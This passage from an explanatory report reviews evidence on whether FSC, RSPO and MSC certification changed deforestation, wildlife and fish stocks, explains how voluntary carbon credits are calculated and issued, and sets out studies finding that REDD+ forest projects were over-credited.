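After certification, the certified forests lost trees half as fast as the others. But they were already losing them more slowly, and clearing fell in both groups. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes, or 0.2 percentage points a year. This is correct only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without certification. Researchers can't observe that, though they can check whether the groups followed similar trends beforehand. (Studies of carbon projects often use a related method, the synthetic control,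 which builds a comparison site from a weighted mix of real ones.)

### Forest clearing under FSC

Blackman and colleagues combined both methods in Mexico. They used satellite images to track 3,010 forest properties from 2001 to 2012, including 64 that held an FSC certificate at some point. They found no significant effect on deforestation, whether they looked at all the years of certification, only the first five, or the two years before certification. They got the same result when they tested northern and southern Mexico separately, and they kept this conclusion in their 2018 journal version.

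The result doesn't prove the effect was zero. These properties lost only about 0.1 percent of their area a year, so there was little clearing to prevent, and the margins of error are wide enough to include a moderate reduction. But an earlier study by Blackman and other co-authors suggests why certification may have changed little. They read more than 1,000 correction requests that auditors had sent to 35 Mexican forest operations, and most concerned minor procedural matters. Newsom and Hewitt, however, read requests sent to 129 certified operations in 21 countries and found that most called for real changes on the ground.

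Certification had more to prevent in Chile, where timber companies were replacing natural forest with pine and eucalyptus plantations. Heilmayr and Lambin (2016), in *Impacts of nonstate, market-driven governance on Chilean forests*, compared three private schemes that prohibited this: FSC, an industry-led certificate called CERTFOR, and a 2003 agreement between two large timber companies, ten environmental groups and Home Depot. They matched properties and compared conversion rates in 1986–2001 and 2001–2011.

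Together, the schemes reduced the annual rate of conversion by 2 to 23 percent. FSC alone had the largest effect, about 0.87 percentage points a year, compared with 0.51 for the 2003 agreement. CERTFOR alone had no significant effect. The combined effect was no longer significant when the researchers allowed for similarities between properties of the same company, but the separate effects of FSC and the agreement remained significant in all three versions of the analysis.

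Even a 23 percent cut looks poor for schemes that all banned conversion outright, though the results understate their effect because the second period began before the companies had joined. Heilmayr and Lambin estimate that the three schemes saved 3,820 hectares from conversion, while owners of the properties they studied converted 124,000 hectares over the full 25 years.

FSC also had mostly good results in Indonesian Borneo. Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak (2015), in *Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia*, used village data from 2000 to 2008 to compare certified and uncertified logging concessions (areas of forest that a company has permission to log). They estimate that FSC reduced deforestation by 5 percentage points and the incidence of air pollution by 31 percent. It had no significant effect on fires, and the certified concessions ended up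 with more small gaps in the forest. Two of the three researchers worked for conservation groups, one of them WWF, which helped to create FSC.

The comparison is more complicated in the Congo Basin, where governments require logging companies to have an approved management plan setting out where and when they may cut, but many companies operate for years without one. *Do Forest-Management Plans and FSC Certification Help Avoid Deforestation* (Tritsch, Le Velly and colleagues, 2019) studied concessions in Cameroon, Gabon, the Republic of Congo and the Central African Republic. The 25 with FSC certificates lost 48 percent less forest between 2000 and 2010 than similar concessions without a plan, though the result was statistically significant only at the looser 10 percent level.

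But every certified concession also had an approved plan. When Tritsch and colleagues compared certified concessions with those that had a plan but no certificate, they found no significant difference in forest loss. Concessions whose plans dated from 2000 to 2005 lost 74 percent less forest than those without a plan, so the benefit may come from the legally required plan. FSC could still help by making companies carry out their plans, but none of these certificates was more than five years old, which left little time for an effect to appear.

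The Chilean companies were clearing natural forest themselves, and a rule required them to stop. In the Congo Basin, the benefit of management plans was concentrated near villages and previously cleared land, which suggests that much of the clearing came from farming and other local uses. A certificate binds the logging company, so its effect on anyone else depends on whether the company can control access to the forest.

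### Elephants and gorillas

Satellite images miss much of the damage that logging does. Gabon lost only 0.22 percent of its forest between 2000 and 2010, but a forest can lose its animals even when the trees remain, because hunters use the logging roads.

Zwerts, Sterck and colleagues looked for this kind of damage in Gabon and the Republic of Congo (*FSC-certified forest management benefits large mammals compared to non-FSC*, 2024). They paired seven FSC-certified concessions with the nearest similar concessions without FSC certification. They set out a grid of 28 to 36 automatic cameras in each concession and collected almost 1.3 million photographs of 55 mammal species in total. The table shows how many times more often the cameras recorded animals in the FSC concessions.

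| Animals | FSC rate compared with non-FSC |
|---|---|
| All mammals | 1.5 times |
| Over 100 kg | 2.7 times |
| 30–100 kg | 2.5 times |
| 10–30 kg | 3.5 times |
| Under 10 kg | No significant difference |
| Forest elephants | 2.5 times |

Hunters prefer large animals, which also recover more slowly, so one would expect this pattern if FSC companies controlled hunting better. The researchers also found fewer cartridges, snares and hunting camps in the FSC concessions. FSC companies close old logging roads, ban the transport of wild meat, supply workers with other meat and pay for patrols.

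The study has no counts from before certification, so although the researchers matched the sites for distance to roads, rivers, settlements and protected areas, they cannot rule out that the FSC concessions had more elephants to begin with. Cameras also record more animals when they move more. Still, Zwerts and colleagues included every FSC company in the region except one that refused access, and the difference for animals over 10 kg appeared in all seven pairs. This is the best evidence that FSC protects wildlife, but surveying the same forests before and after certification would make it much stronger.

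### RSPO plantations

The main study of RSPO is *Effect of oil palm sustainability certification on deforestation and fire in Indonesia*, by Carlson, Heilmayr and colleagues (2018). They used satellite data from 2001 to 2015 for about 188,000 square kilometres of plantations and estimated that certification cut deforestation by a third, from 9.8 to 6.6 percent of the remaining forest a year. They found no effect on fires or on forest loss in peatland.

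The one-third reduction applied to very little forest. Most plantations had already lost most of their trees before they were certified, and by 2015 the certified ones held less than 1 percent of the forest left on Indonesian oil palm plantations. *Zero-deforestation commitments in Indonesia's palm oil sector* (Stigler, Grabs and colleagues, 2026) summarises later research which found that clearing elsewhere offset the reduction. RSPO therefore seems to have slowed clearing on its members' land without saving much forest in Indonesia as a whole.

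These results mostly reflect the weaker rules RSPO had before it banned clearing regrown forest in November 2018. The ban's effect is harder to establish because by then growers were clearing much less forest, whether or not they had promised to stop.

Stigler and colleagues studied separate pledges by palm oil companies to stop buying from or planting on newly cleared land. In one comparison, they linked plantations to the owners of the mills they supplied. From 2001 to 2012, oil palm expansion cleared about 7.1 percent of the forest a year, both on plantations linked to a pledge and on those that were not. In 2018–2020, the rates were 0.48 percent with a pledge and 0.62 percent without. The companies had largely kept their promises, but the rate fell by only 0.12 percentage points more on plantations linked to a pledge, a difference that was not significant. The researchers attribute the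 general decline to economic conditions and government policy.

Another possible explanation is that growers outside the supply chains of companies with pledges may have stopped clearing too, to keep future customers, because those companies controlled most of Indonesia's refining capacity. Comparing growers inside and outside those supply chains would miss this effect. But a company that reports no deforestation among its suppliers has shown compliance, which is weaker evidence than a fall in deforestation that would not have happened without the pledges.

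### Fish stocks under the MSC label

Selection is an even bigger problem for the MSC, because a fishery usually needs a fairly healthy stock to pass. *Eco-Label Conveys Reliable Information on Fish Stock Health to Seafood Consumers* (Gutiérrez, Valencia and colleagues, 2012) compared 45 certified stocks with 179 uncertified ones. It found that 74 percent of the certified stocks were above the size that would support the largest long-term catch, against 44 percent of the others. Certified stocks had also grown by an average of 46 percent over ten years, compared with 9 percent for uncertified ones.

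This is evidence that the label is informative, but it does not show that certification made the stocks grow, because well-managed fisheries with growing stocks were the most likely to apply. Some of the researchers also worked for the MSC.

In *Evaluation and legal assessment of certified seafood*, Froese and Proelss (2012) were more critical of the label's accuracy. They judged that 31 percent of the MSC-certified stocks with enough data were too small and still fished too hard. MSC staff objected that Froese and Proelss had set the threshold for an overfished stock higher than fisheries managers normally do. Both papers are old, and neither estimated what the same fisheries would have done without a certificate.

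### Land rights in Indonesia

Bartley's *Rules without Rights* explains why certification can fail even when a company wants it and the auditor is competent. FSC requires companies to respect the customary land rights of local communities. But Indonesian law put most forest under state control, and the government gave companies concessions on land that villagers regarded as their own. Even a company that negotiated with a village could not give the villagers a legal title that the state refused to recognise.

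Auditors then had to decide whether a company had done enough about a dispute that only the government could settle. Local politics made this harder, because officials and rival village leaders often disagreed about who could speak for a community. Bartley contrasts Indonesia with China, where FSC spread faster partly because an authoritarian government left less room for such disputes to surface. Rapid certification can therefore be a bad sign for land rights. Indonesia's Constitutional Court ruled in 2013 that customary forests were not state forests, but communities still needed official recognition before they could benefit.

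Chile had a similar problem despite its better results on forest clearing. According to *The impacts of forest certification for Chilean forestry businesses*, certification encouraged companies to obey the law, and FSC pushed them further than CERTFOR had. But certification did not resolve long-standing conflicts over Indigenous land claims and workers' rights.

### Greenpeace's case against certification

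Greenpeace helped found FSC, but Greenpeace International gave up its membership in 2018, saying that FSC no longer protected forests consistently, especially in countries with weak government. Its 2021 report *Destruction: Certified* extended the criticism to nine schemes, including FSC, PEFC and RSPO. Greenpeace argued that certified companies were still linked to forest destruction, that many schemes could not trace products properly, and that labels did nothing to reduce demand for wood and palm oil. It wanted governments to ban the sale of goods linked to deforestation instead of leaving the choice to shoppers.

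Scheme operators usually reply that certification works alongside laws and better enforcement and was never meant to stop deforestation on its own. They also point out that a company without a certificate may face no independent inspection.

Greenpeace is right that certification's total effect has been small. RSPO's gains in Indonesia were modest and partly offset by deforestation elsewhere, and Chilean companies kept converting forest despite rules that prohibited it. But Greenpeace's argument gives less reason to abandon certification where it already works. If the FSC companies in Gabon stopped patrolling their roads for hunters, a law against importing timber from deforested land would not bring the patrols back, because hunting does not cause deforestation.

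### Where the evidence is positive, null or missing

Researchers have studied social outcomes less than forest cover. The best evidence on RSPO comes from Santika, Wilson and colleagues (2021), who compared poverty across 36,311 Indonesian villages between 2000 and 2018. Certification was associated with less poverty in villages that already relied mainly on selling goods or labour, but not in those that had relied mainly on subsistence farming.

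| Outcome | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Forest clearing, FSC | Positive in Chile and Indonesian Borneo; null in Mexico; no clear gain over legal plans in the Congo Basin |
| Large mammals, FSC | Positive, but without counts from before certification |
| Forest clearing, RSPO | Positive on certified plantations; little gain for Indonesia as a whole |
| Fires and peatland forest, RSPO | Null |
| Village poverty, RSPO | Positive in market villages only |
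| Fish stocks, MSC | Certified stocks are healthier; the effect of certification is unknown |
| Land disputes, FSC | Often unresolved in Indonesia and Chile |
| Water, emissions and labour, Bonsucro | No comparable study |

Bonsucro's requirements are largely numerical, so its effects should be among the easiest to measure. Smith, Nelson and colleagues (2019) estimated that its standard would greatly reduce water use and emissions if every sugarcane grower met it. But that estimate does not show whether certified mills have changed anything to get their certificates.

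## How a voluntary carbon credit is calculated and issued

Unlike an FSC certificate, a carbon credit is worthless if the project behind it changed nothing. A developer must therefore estimate the baseline, meaning what emissions would have been without the project, before it has any credits to sell. Neither the auditor nor the buyer can observe the baseline.

The main programmes that issue voluntary credits are the American Carbon Registry, the Climate Action Reserve, the Gold Standard and the Verified Carbon Standard (VCS), which Verra now runs.

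### Who set up the main standards

The American Carbon Registry is the oldest. Two American environmental groups, Environmental Defense Fund and Environmental Resources Trust, founded it in 1996 as the GHG Registry, a year before governments agreed on the Kyoto Protocol. It let companies record their greenhouse gas emissions, and issued its first credits for projects in 2002, according to the World Bank's *American Carbon Registry*. It joined the non-profit Winrock International in 2007 and now calls itself ACR, according to Offset Guide's *Understanding Carbon Credits*.

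The Climate Action Reserve also began as an emissions registry. In the California Climate Action Registry's account, a group of chief executives asked the state for one because they expected regulation and wanted credit for cuts they had already made. California created the registry by law in 2001. After the state passed its main climate law in 2006, the organisation used its experience in emissions accounting to write rules for offset projects, according to the Climate Action Reserve's *Celebrating Our Twenty Year Anniversary* (2021).

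WWF started the Gold Standard because it distrusted projects under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism (CDM). By July 2003, developers had proposed more than 40 projects. WWF complained in *The Gold Standard* that a number of them had failed to show that their emission reductions depended on revenue from credits, a condition called additionality. It feared that such projects would swamp the market and keep prices low. WWF sent a draft of a stricter standard to more than 700 people and organisations, received about 50 comments, and limited the final version to renewable energy and energy efficiency.

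Mark Kenber, who had worked on the Gold Standard at WWF, moved to the Climate Group, a British think tank, in 2004. More than a dozen voluntary standards were appearing, and he wanted common rules for them. In Verra's history of the VCS, he recalls aiming for at least as much rigour as the CDM "with a lot less bureaucracy". The Climate Group published the first version of the VCS in March 2006 with three business-backed partners: the International Emissions Trading Association, the World Economic Forum and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development.

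Oil companies, project developers, NGOs and climate scientists all took part in the talks, so the founders limited each sector to 25 percent of the steering committee and required a two-thirds majority for decisions. The rules resemble FSC's, perhaps because Edwin Aalders, who managed the work for the emissions trading association, had helped set up FSC while at the auditing company SGS. Marc Stuart, a founding board member who had also co-founded a carbon project company, says everyone agreed that "this thing shouldn't exist in ten or 20 years" because governments would have taken over. But by 2024 the VCS was the largest independent programme by volume of credits, according to Offset Guide.

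### What they borrowed from the Kyoto Protocol

The CDM already had a project design document, approved auditors and published methods for estimating emission cuts, and private programmes could save a lot of work by using them. Green's finding that 79 percent of standards recognised Kyoto rules applies only to standards that covered offsets. Across her whole network of 41 public and private standards, which included rules for company accounts, 37.5 percent recognised the CDM. This was a larger share than recognised any other standard in the network, although the CDM itself recognised none of the others.

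Programmes borrowed from the CDM in different ways. The Gold Standard added its own checks to the CDM's design document and told developers to use the same auditors they would have hired for the CDM. The VCS adopted whole CDM methods, and Verra's list of active methods still includes several with CDM codes, such as ACM0001, which covers projects that burn or use landfill gas. According to Verra's *VCS Program Guide* (2025), the VCS also takes its core requirements for measurement and auditing from the International Organization for Standardization.

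Green predicted in 2013 that the CDM's rules would outlast the CDM because private programmes had copied them so widely, and Verra's list supports that prediction. But the CDM offered much less help with forests. Governments excluded forest protection from it in 2001 and gave tree-planting projects only temporary credits, which few buyers wanted. In early 2006 the VCS founders planned to leave forests out too, at least at first. Kenber wanted each credit to represent a reduction that lasted 100 years, and nobody could promise that a forest would stand that long.

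Toby Janson-Smith, who managed a separate standard for forest and farm projects, recruited scientists to find a solution. In April 2006 one of them, Bernhard Schlamadinger, proposed that every project put some of its credits into a shared reserve, as a kind of insurance. The reserve addressed the worry about fires but not the problem of inflated baselines, which Ken Newcombe, who chaired the VCS working group on land use, had seen governments produce when he worked at the World Bank. The VCS went ahead, and in 2010 recognised its first methods for crediting avoided deforestation.

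### From method to retirement

A project to protect a tropical forest under the VCS starts from a method, which specifies which projects qualify, how to set the baseline and what to measure. For years any NGO, company or government agency could propose a method. Verra reviewed it, an auditor assessed it and the public commented. Verra at first paid a royalty to those who wrote a method, but it now develops most methods itself.

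The developer applies the method in a design document, mapping the project area, calculating the baseline and arguing that the project is additional. An auditor then checks the design, a step called validation. If Verra accepts the auditor's report, it registers the project.

Before a registered project can receive credits, the developer has to protect the forest for some time and measure how much of it disappears anyway. The developer puts the results in a monitoring report, which an auditor verifies. Green compared issuing credits without this kind of outside verification to printing money, and found that 89 percent of private offset standards required it.

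After a final review, Verra issues the credits. Under Verra's *Registration and Issuance Process*, the registry checks that no project appears twice, assigns each credit a serial number and records when a buyer retires it (uses it up).

The table shows who earns money along the way, using the fees that Verra (2026) published in July.

| Step | Who does the work | Who earns what |
|---|---|---|
| Design document | Developer, often with consultants | Verra: $1,500 to list the project |
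| Validation | Auditor | Auditor: a fee negotiated with the developer |
| Registration | Verra | Verra: $3,750 |
| Monitoring | Developer | Field staff and contractors: wages and fees |
| Verification | Auditor | Auditor: another negotiated fee |
| Issuance | Verra | Verra: $2,500 for the review, plus $0.23 per tonne claimed |
| Sale | Developer and traders | Developer: the sale price; Verra: $0.02 per credit transferred |
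| Retirement | Buyer | Verra: $0.02 per credit |

Account holders also pay Verra $750 to open an account and $750 a year to keep it. Auditors pay Verra at least $5,000 a year for their approved status.

Other programmes charge in similar ways. The Gold Standard collects $0.25 per credit or, if the developer prefers, a share of the proceeds. ACR (2026) charges nothing at issuance but charges a fee per credit at a later step called activation.

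### The formula

Two subtractions turn a project's measurements into credits:

net reduction = baseline emissions − project emissions − leakage

tradable credits = net reduction − buffer

Project emissions are those that still occur while the project is running, including emissions from any forest it fails to save. Leakage is the increase in emissions that the project causes elsewhere. A farmer who can no longer clear land inside the project area may clear land outside it, and a fall in one forest's timber supply may lead to more logging in another.

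The buffer is the shared reserve that Schlamadinger proposed. Earlier versions required the same contribution from every project, but his set each contribution by the risk of losing the forest, based on factors such as natural disasters, land ownership and the quality of government. If a fire destroys trees that have already earned credits, the programme cancels an equal number of credits from the buffer, and the buyers keep theirs. Verra has begun a trial that lets developers use insurance instead of the buffer, according to Biochar Today's *Verra Wins Integrity Council Approval for VCS Version 5 Program Standards*.

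In this invented example, a developer predicts that people would clear 1,000 hectares of a forest each year without its project. With the project, they clear 200. Each cleared hectare releases 400 tonnes of carbon dioxide, leakage cancels 10 percent of the reduction, and the project must put 15 percent of the net result into the buffer. The last column repeats the calculation assuming that people would actually have cleared only 400 hectares without the project.

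| Tonnes per year | Developer's baseline: 1,000 hectares | True baseline: 400 hectares |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline emissions | 400,000 | 160,000 |
| Project emissions (200 hectares) | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| Reduction before leakage | 320,000 | 80,000 |
| Leakage (10%) | 32,000 | 8,000 |
| **Net reduction** | **288,000** | **72,000** |
| Buffer (15%) | 43,200 | 10,800 |
| **Tradable credits** | **244,800** | **61,200** |

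The developer's baseline is two and a half times the correct figure, but its claimed reduction is four times the correct figure, because the formula subtracts the same 200 hectares of actual loss from both baselines. If people would have cleared only 200 hectares without the project, the project would have prevented no clearing, and the developer could still sell 244,800 credits.

The project can receive too many credits even if every part of this calculation except the baseline is accurate. Satellites can confirm that people cleared 200 hectares, and foresters can measure sample plots to check the carbon in the trees. The buffer covers only tonnes that the project saved and later lost, so it doesn't make up for tonnes the project never saved. Even if the forest never burns, buyers hold 172,800 more credits than the project's total net reduction.

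### Who gains from a high baseline

Each additional hectare in the example's baseline produces 306 more credits. At a hypothetical price of $5 a credit, the inflated baseline earns the developer an extra $918,000 a year for no additional work in the forest.

The auditor risks losing a client by rejecting the baseline. Verra's levy would be $56,304 on the inflated claim and $14,076 on the accurate one. Buyers also benefit, because a larger supply of credits tends to lower the price and they can still claim a full tonne for each credit. The people who lose are outside the transaction, including anyone harmed by the extra warming and developers with accurate baselines, who have to compete with cheaper credits.

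The way Verra charges its levy removes part of its conflict of interest. It charges for the tonnes a project claims after the buffer deduction, even if its reviewers approve fewer. If a project claims 100,000 tonnes and Verra approves 50,000, the project still pays $23,000, so a strict review doesn't reduce Verra's levy income. But Verra still earns more if a method lets every project claim more tonnes. In a trial planned to run through September 2026, Verra also sold faster reviews at a price that depended on how many credits a project expected, according to ESG Post's *Verra trials fast-track queue for carbon project reviews*. Verra said it would spend the proceeds on more reviewers.

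Verra (2026) reported a loss of $19 million for 2024 and an unaudited loss of about $1 million for 2025, after Verra had cut its annual costs by roughly a third. These losses mean that tightening a widely used method could be expensive for Verra, but they don't show that it approved bad credits to raise income.

Buyers do have one strong reason to want accurate credits. A standard-setter told Green that companies buying offsets were careful because "one false step would sink them". But the risk is real only if someone exposes the bad credits, and a buyer who checks the design document will find a baseline that an auditor has approved.

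Verra's history of the VCS defends the use of uncertain baselines, arguing that experts will never agree on a single answer and that programmes should look for the range where most of them agree. Uncertainty would be less harmful if the errors went both ways, because estimates that were too low would partly make up for those that were too high. But developers who can choose among several reasonable estimates have a financial reason to prefer the highest.

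The Gold Standard's first rules addressed this by requiring developers to use the lowest baseline when data were uncertain or more than one method was credible. In the forest example, a developer who considered anything from 400 to 1,000 hectares plausible would have had to choose 400. Such a rule denies some good projects credits they deserve, and auditors still have to decide which estimates are credible.

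### Baselines from a risk map

Verra has taken a different approach for forests. Its older methods drew on research from the mid-2000s, in which researchers recommended mapping past deforestation around a project, identifying its causes and using a computer model to predict future losses. They had found no model that worked everywhere, so they told developers to combine models with judgment. This was sensible scientific advice, but it left important choices to the developers, who would sell the credits.

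In 2019 Verra began work on a replacement, now called VM0048. Under this method, Verra calculates how much forest would disappear, instead of the developer. It starts with deforestation across a whole jurisdiction, such as a country or a Brazilian state, then uses a risk map to divide the expected loss among the jurisdiction's forests. Places where clearing is more likely, such as land near roads and recent clearings, get a larger share.

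Suppose a state is expected to lose 10,000 hectares of forest a year, and the map places 4 percent of that risk inside the project. The project's baseline is then 400 hectares a year, regardless of the developer's own estimate. The shares have to add up to the state's total, so developers can't each claim most of the expected loss for their own forest.

Verra charges $10,000 plus $0.25 per hectare for this service, up to $150,000. The fee depends on the size of the forest, not the predicted loss, so Verra doesn't earn more for a higher baseline either.

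A baseline from a map can still be wrong. If a new government enforces its forest laws and clearing falls across the state, a prediction based on earlier years will be too high for every project. A map can also be right on average but wrong about particular places. Developers know their land well and may put their projects where the map overstates the risk of clearing, while those with land where it understates the risk don't enroll. The method also leaves each project to estimate its own leakage, and it does not change who pays the auditor.

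The method has taken years to put into practice. In January 2026 Verra published final maps for the Brazilian states of Amazonas, Acre and Rondônia, and said it aimed to issue the first credits under the method that year. The rules for forests that owners have permission to clear, and for gradual damage such as unplanned logging, were still being developed.

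## Evidence that offset projects were over-credited

Verra issued hundreds of millions of credits to forest projects under the methods it used before the map-based baselines. Since 2020, researchers have estimated how much forest would have disappeared without those projects. The main studies all found over-crediting, meaning that programmes issued more credits than the tonnes of emissions avoided. Their estimates range from about four to about sixteen times too many credits.

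The projects are known as REDD+ projects, after a United Nations term for reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation.

### A stand-in for the unprotected forest

Most of these studies use the synthetic control method. Researchers collect unprotected areas that resemble the project area in features such as slope, tree cover and distance from towns. They then weight these areas so that their average deforestation follows the project area's as closely as possible in the years before the project began. This weighted combination is called the synthetic control, and researchers use its deforestation after the start date to estimate what would have happened in the project area without protection.

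In this invented example, two unprotected areas each get a weight of 50 percent.

| Hectares lost per year | Before the project | After it started |
|---|---|---|
| Area A | 20 | 30 |
| Area B | 60 | 90 |
| Synthetic control (average of A and B) | 40 | 60 |
| Project area | 40 | 45 |

Deforestation rose to 45 hectares a year in the project area and to 60 in the synthetic control, so the project saved 15 hectares a year. If the developer had predicted a loss of 200 hectares a year, it would have claimed to save 155, about ten times the actual saving.

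Unlike a developer's baseline, a synthetic control uses what later happened in real forests, so it reflects changes in crop prices or law enforcement that nobody predicted. Its accuracy depends on how closely those forests match the project area. Researchers check this by leaving some years before the project began out of the matching, then comparing forest loss in the synthetic control and the project area over those years. They also run placebo tests, which apply the same calculation to areas with no project. If those areas often show equally large "effects", the project's result could be due to chance.

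### Twelve projects in the Brazilian Amazon

*Overstated carbon emission reductions from voluntary REDD+ projects in the Brazilian Amazon* (West, Börner and colleagues, 2020) compared 12 Verra-registered projects with synthetic controls built from rural properties without a project. Four projects had consistently less deforestation than their controls, and only one of these, Maísa, passed the placebo test. Even at Maísa, nearly 40 percent of the 50,000 credits issued may not have been additional.

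Government policy explains part of the gap. Brazil sharply reduced deforestation in the Amazon between 2004 and 2012, while most of the projects' baselines assumed that earlier rates would continue. A project could therefore earn credits for a decline that the government had caused.

The exception was the Suruí project, in an Indigenous territory, whose baseline came from a model built with local participation. This baseline was cautious, predicting less deforestation than the synthetic control showed, but the project still failed to keep out illegal loggers and miners.

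In 2022, Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues reported a more favourable result in *A global evaluation of the effectiveness of voluntary REDD+ projects*. They compared small squares of satellite imagery inside 40 projects with similar squares elsewhere and found that deforestation was 47 percent lower in the projects over their first five years. The reductions were small in absolute terms because most of the forests would have faced little clearing anyway.

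A project can halve deforestation and still receive far too many credits. If it cuts the annual loss from 0.4 to 0.2 percent of the forest but its baseline predicted 2 percent, it will claim nine times the reduction it achieved.

### The January 2023 investigation

On 18 January 2023 the Guardian, the German newspaper Die Zeit and SourceMaterial, a non-profit newsroom, published an investigation of Verra's forest credits. The Guardian said in its headline that more than 90 percent of them were worthless. The journalists relied on the two earlier studies and an unpublished one by West's team. They also calculated that Verra should not have issued 94 percent of the credits from 29 projects.

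Verra called the article "patently unreliable". It complained that the journalists had not published their calculation, and that they had compared the studies' results with developers' predictions instead of the credits Verra later issued. It also accused them of hiding disagreements between the studies. West's team had found lower deforestation at 33 percent of the 12 Brazilian projects, while Guizar-Coutiño's team had found it at 92 percent.

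These criticisms are reasonable, and "worthless" was too strong for projects that may have halved deforestation. But even the 2022 evaluation, which Verra judged "mostly reliable", doesn't support the credits. Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, later calculated from that evaluation's results that the projects had achieved only 42 percent of their credited reductions.

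### Six countries and 89 million credits

That August, West's team published its new study in *Science*, covering 26 project sites in Cambodia, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Peru, Tanzania and Zambia. According to Inside Climate News' *Carbon Offsets to Reduce Deforestation Are Significantly Overestimating Their Impact*, only eight showed any evidence of reduced deforestation. Developers of the 18 projects that had published enough data for the researchers to check their credits had expected to generate up to 89 million credits by 2020, but the researchers estimated that only 5.4 million of these, or 6.1 percent, represented real reductions.

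*Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reported that buyers had already used 14.6 million of these projects' credits to offset their emissions, almost three times the number of tonnes the researchers estimated the projects had saved. The researchers suggested that some developers had relied on alarming past trends, that baselines fixed for ten years had gone out of date, and that other developers may have inflated their baselines deliberately. They could not tell from the data which explanation mattered most.

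Verra's *A non-dogmatic critique of West et al. (2023)* (2023) objected that the study had analysed only 24 of 93 registered projects. It also said that many control areas were hundreds of kilometres from the projects they were compared with and had been chosen without considering local farming or access to markets. Each synthetic control was built from one to nine areas, and two projects had only one. Verra asked why such an area should be a better guide than one a developer had chosen with local knowledge. It also considered the global satellite dataset too inconsistent for measuring deforestation.

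Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023) criticized the study in more detail in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*. For example, the study compared a rainforest project in the Democratic Republic of Congo with four areas, three of them mostly savanna. None of the four was in a logging concession, although the project was meant to stop logging in one. Of 30 synthetic controls, 24 failed stricter tests of fit. Removing one filtering step from the study's method reversed the result at seven sites.

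They also found two calculation errors. West's team had counted the credits that developers predicted, about 89 million, instead of the roughly 65 million that the projects had issued. It had also used the wrong deforestation totals to convert hectares into tonnes. Correcting both errors would raise the share of real credits from 6.1 to 9.8 percent.

Several of these critics worked for Space Intelligence, a forest-mapping company, and one sat on an advisory group for Verra's standard. Their objections about matching are still serious, especially for individual projects. But even after their corrections to the arithmetic, more than 90 percent of the credits remain unsupported, so the credits can be defended only if better data and controls would give a very different result.

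### Do the later studies answer Verra?

*Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) has since addressed the complaint about sample size. It evaluated 52 projects in 12 countries, divided into 66 units, using synthetic controls. Eos, a science magazine, reported that deforestation was significantly lower than in the controls in 32 percent of the units and higher in 17 percent. Only 19 percent met their reported emissions targets, and forest protection supported 13.2 percent of the credits.

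The broadest assessment, *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026), combines six evaluations of 44 projects, or 45 percent of those producing credits by 2020. The evaluations used several satellite datasets and different ways of choosing controls. On average across the evaluations, 36 of the 44 projects reduced deforestation, but the reduction was statistically significant in only 12.

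Together, the projects claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations supported (95 percent confidence interval: 5.4 to 26.5). The average for individual projects was lower, at 4.1 times, because a few projects with very large claims were also among the most over-credited. Without the nine biggest issuers, the combined figure falls to about four. Three projects, two in Madagascar and one in Peru, claimed less than they achieved.

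Swinfield and colleagues took the claims from the projects' monitoring reports, which avoids the mistake of counting predictions. They also tested the objection that global satellite datasets miss a lot of clearing. If that were true, the datasets should show less deforestation than the projects' own maps of the same land. In 36 project areas, the independent global dataset showed more, with a median of 0.26 percent a year against 0.17 percent in the projects' maps. They could not repeat this test in the areas developers had used to set baselines, because project documents did not give deforestation rates for those areas.

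The objection about controls is harder to settle. If developers put their projects where a new road or a land dispute was about to cause clearing, control areas that look the same in satellite images would face less risk of it, and the study would underestimate what the projects achieved.

Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026), in *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, calculated how strong such a hidden factor would have to be to explain the apparent over-crediting. Statisticians used similar reasoning in the 1950s, when a sceptic suggested that a genetic trait might cause people both to smoke and to get lung cancer. To explain smokers' ninefold risk, the trait would have had to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers.

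In the forest study, the team had comparable claims for 23 projects, which together reported 3.9 times as much avoided deforestation as the team estimated. Five had claimed too little and 18 too much. The strongest factor the team measured was accessibility, meaning travel time to the nearest town. A hidden factor equally strong would explain the gap at five of the 18 projects, leaving 13 over-credited. A hidden factor three times as strong would still leave six over-credited.

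| Study | Projects behind the estimate | Share of the claim supported |
|---|---|---|
| West and colleagues, as published in *Science* | 18 | 6% of predicted credits |
| Tang and colleagues | 52 | 13% of credits |
| Swinfield and colleagues | 44 | 9% of avoided deforestation |
| Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues | 23 | 26% of avoided deforestation |

These studies are not fully independent, because they cover many of the same projects and West and Guizar-Coutiño both worked on the Swinfield study. But Tang's team was separate and got a similar result. Verra's objection to the sample no longer has much force, and its objection to the satellite data is much weaker than it was. Its point about controls still applies to any single project, because estimates for the same project can differ widely between studies. But only an implausibly large error could explain the overall gap.

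### Where the extra forest credits came from

Under the older methods, developers based their predictions on past clearing in a reference area they chose themselves. For the 17 projects where Swinfield and colleagues had maps of both areas, the reference areas were easier to reach and had less forest left than the project areas, two signs of greater pressure to clear. At one project in Peru, the average journey to a health centre took 25.5 hours from the project area and 13.8 hours from the reference area next to it.

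The researchers then replaced parts of their own calculation with the developers' choices, one at a time, to see how the estimate changed.

| Calculation | Median avoided deforestation per year |
|---|---|
| Independent estimate | 0.18% |
| With the project's own figure for forest lost inside it | 0.20% |
| With the developer's reference area as well | 0.64% |
| Adjusted for the lower losses that projects' own maps detect | 0.35% |
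| Figure the projects claimed | 0.95% |

The reference area made a large difference, but the biggest jump is in the last row, which the researchers attribute to the models that predicted future clearing. The split between the two causes is rough because there were only 17 projects. For most projects they examined, another approved method or different settings would have given a more believable number, so developers could claim too much without breaking Verra's rules.

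Under Verra's new method, developers no longer choose the reference area, but the method still relies on forecasts of deforestation. In jurisdictions without projects, such forecasts have differed from actual deforestation by as much as 100 percent. Swinfield and colleagues would issue credits only after comparing the project with real control areas. Developers would then not know how many credits to expect, which would make it harder to raise money at the start.

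### Wind farms, waste gases and managed forests

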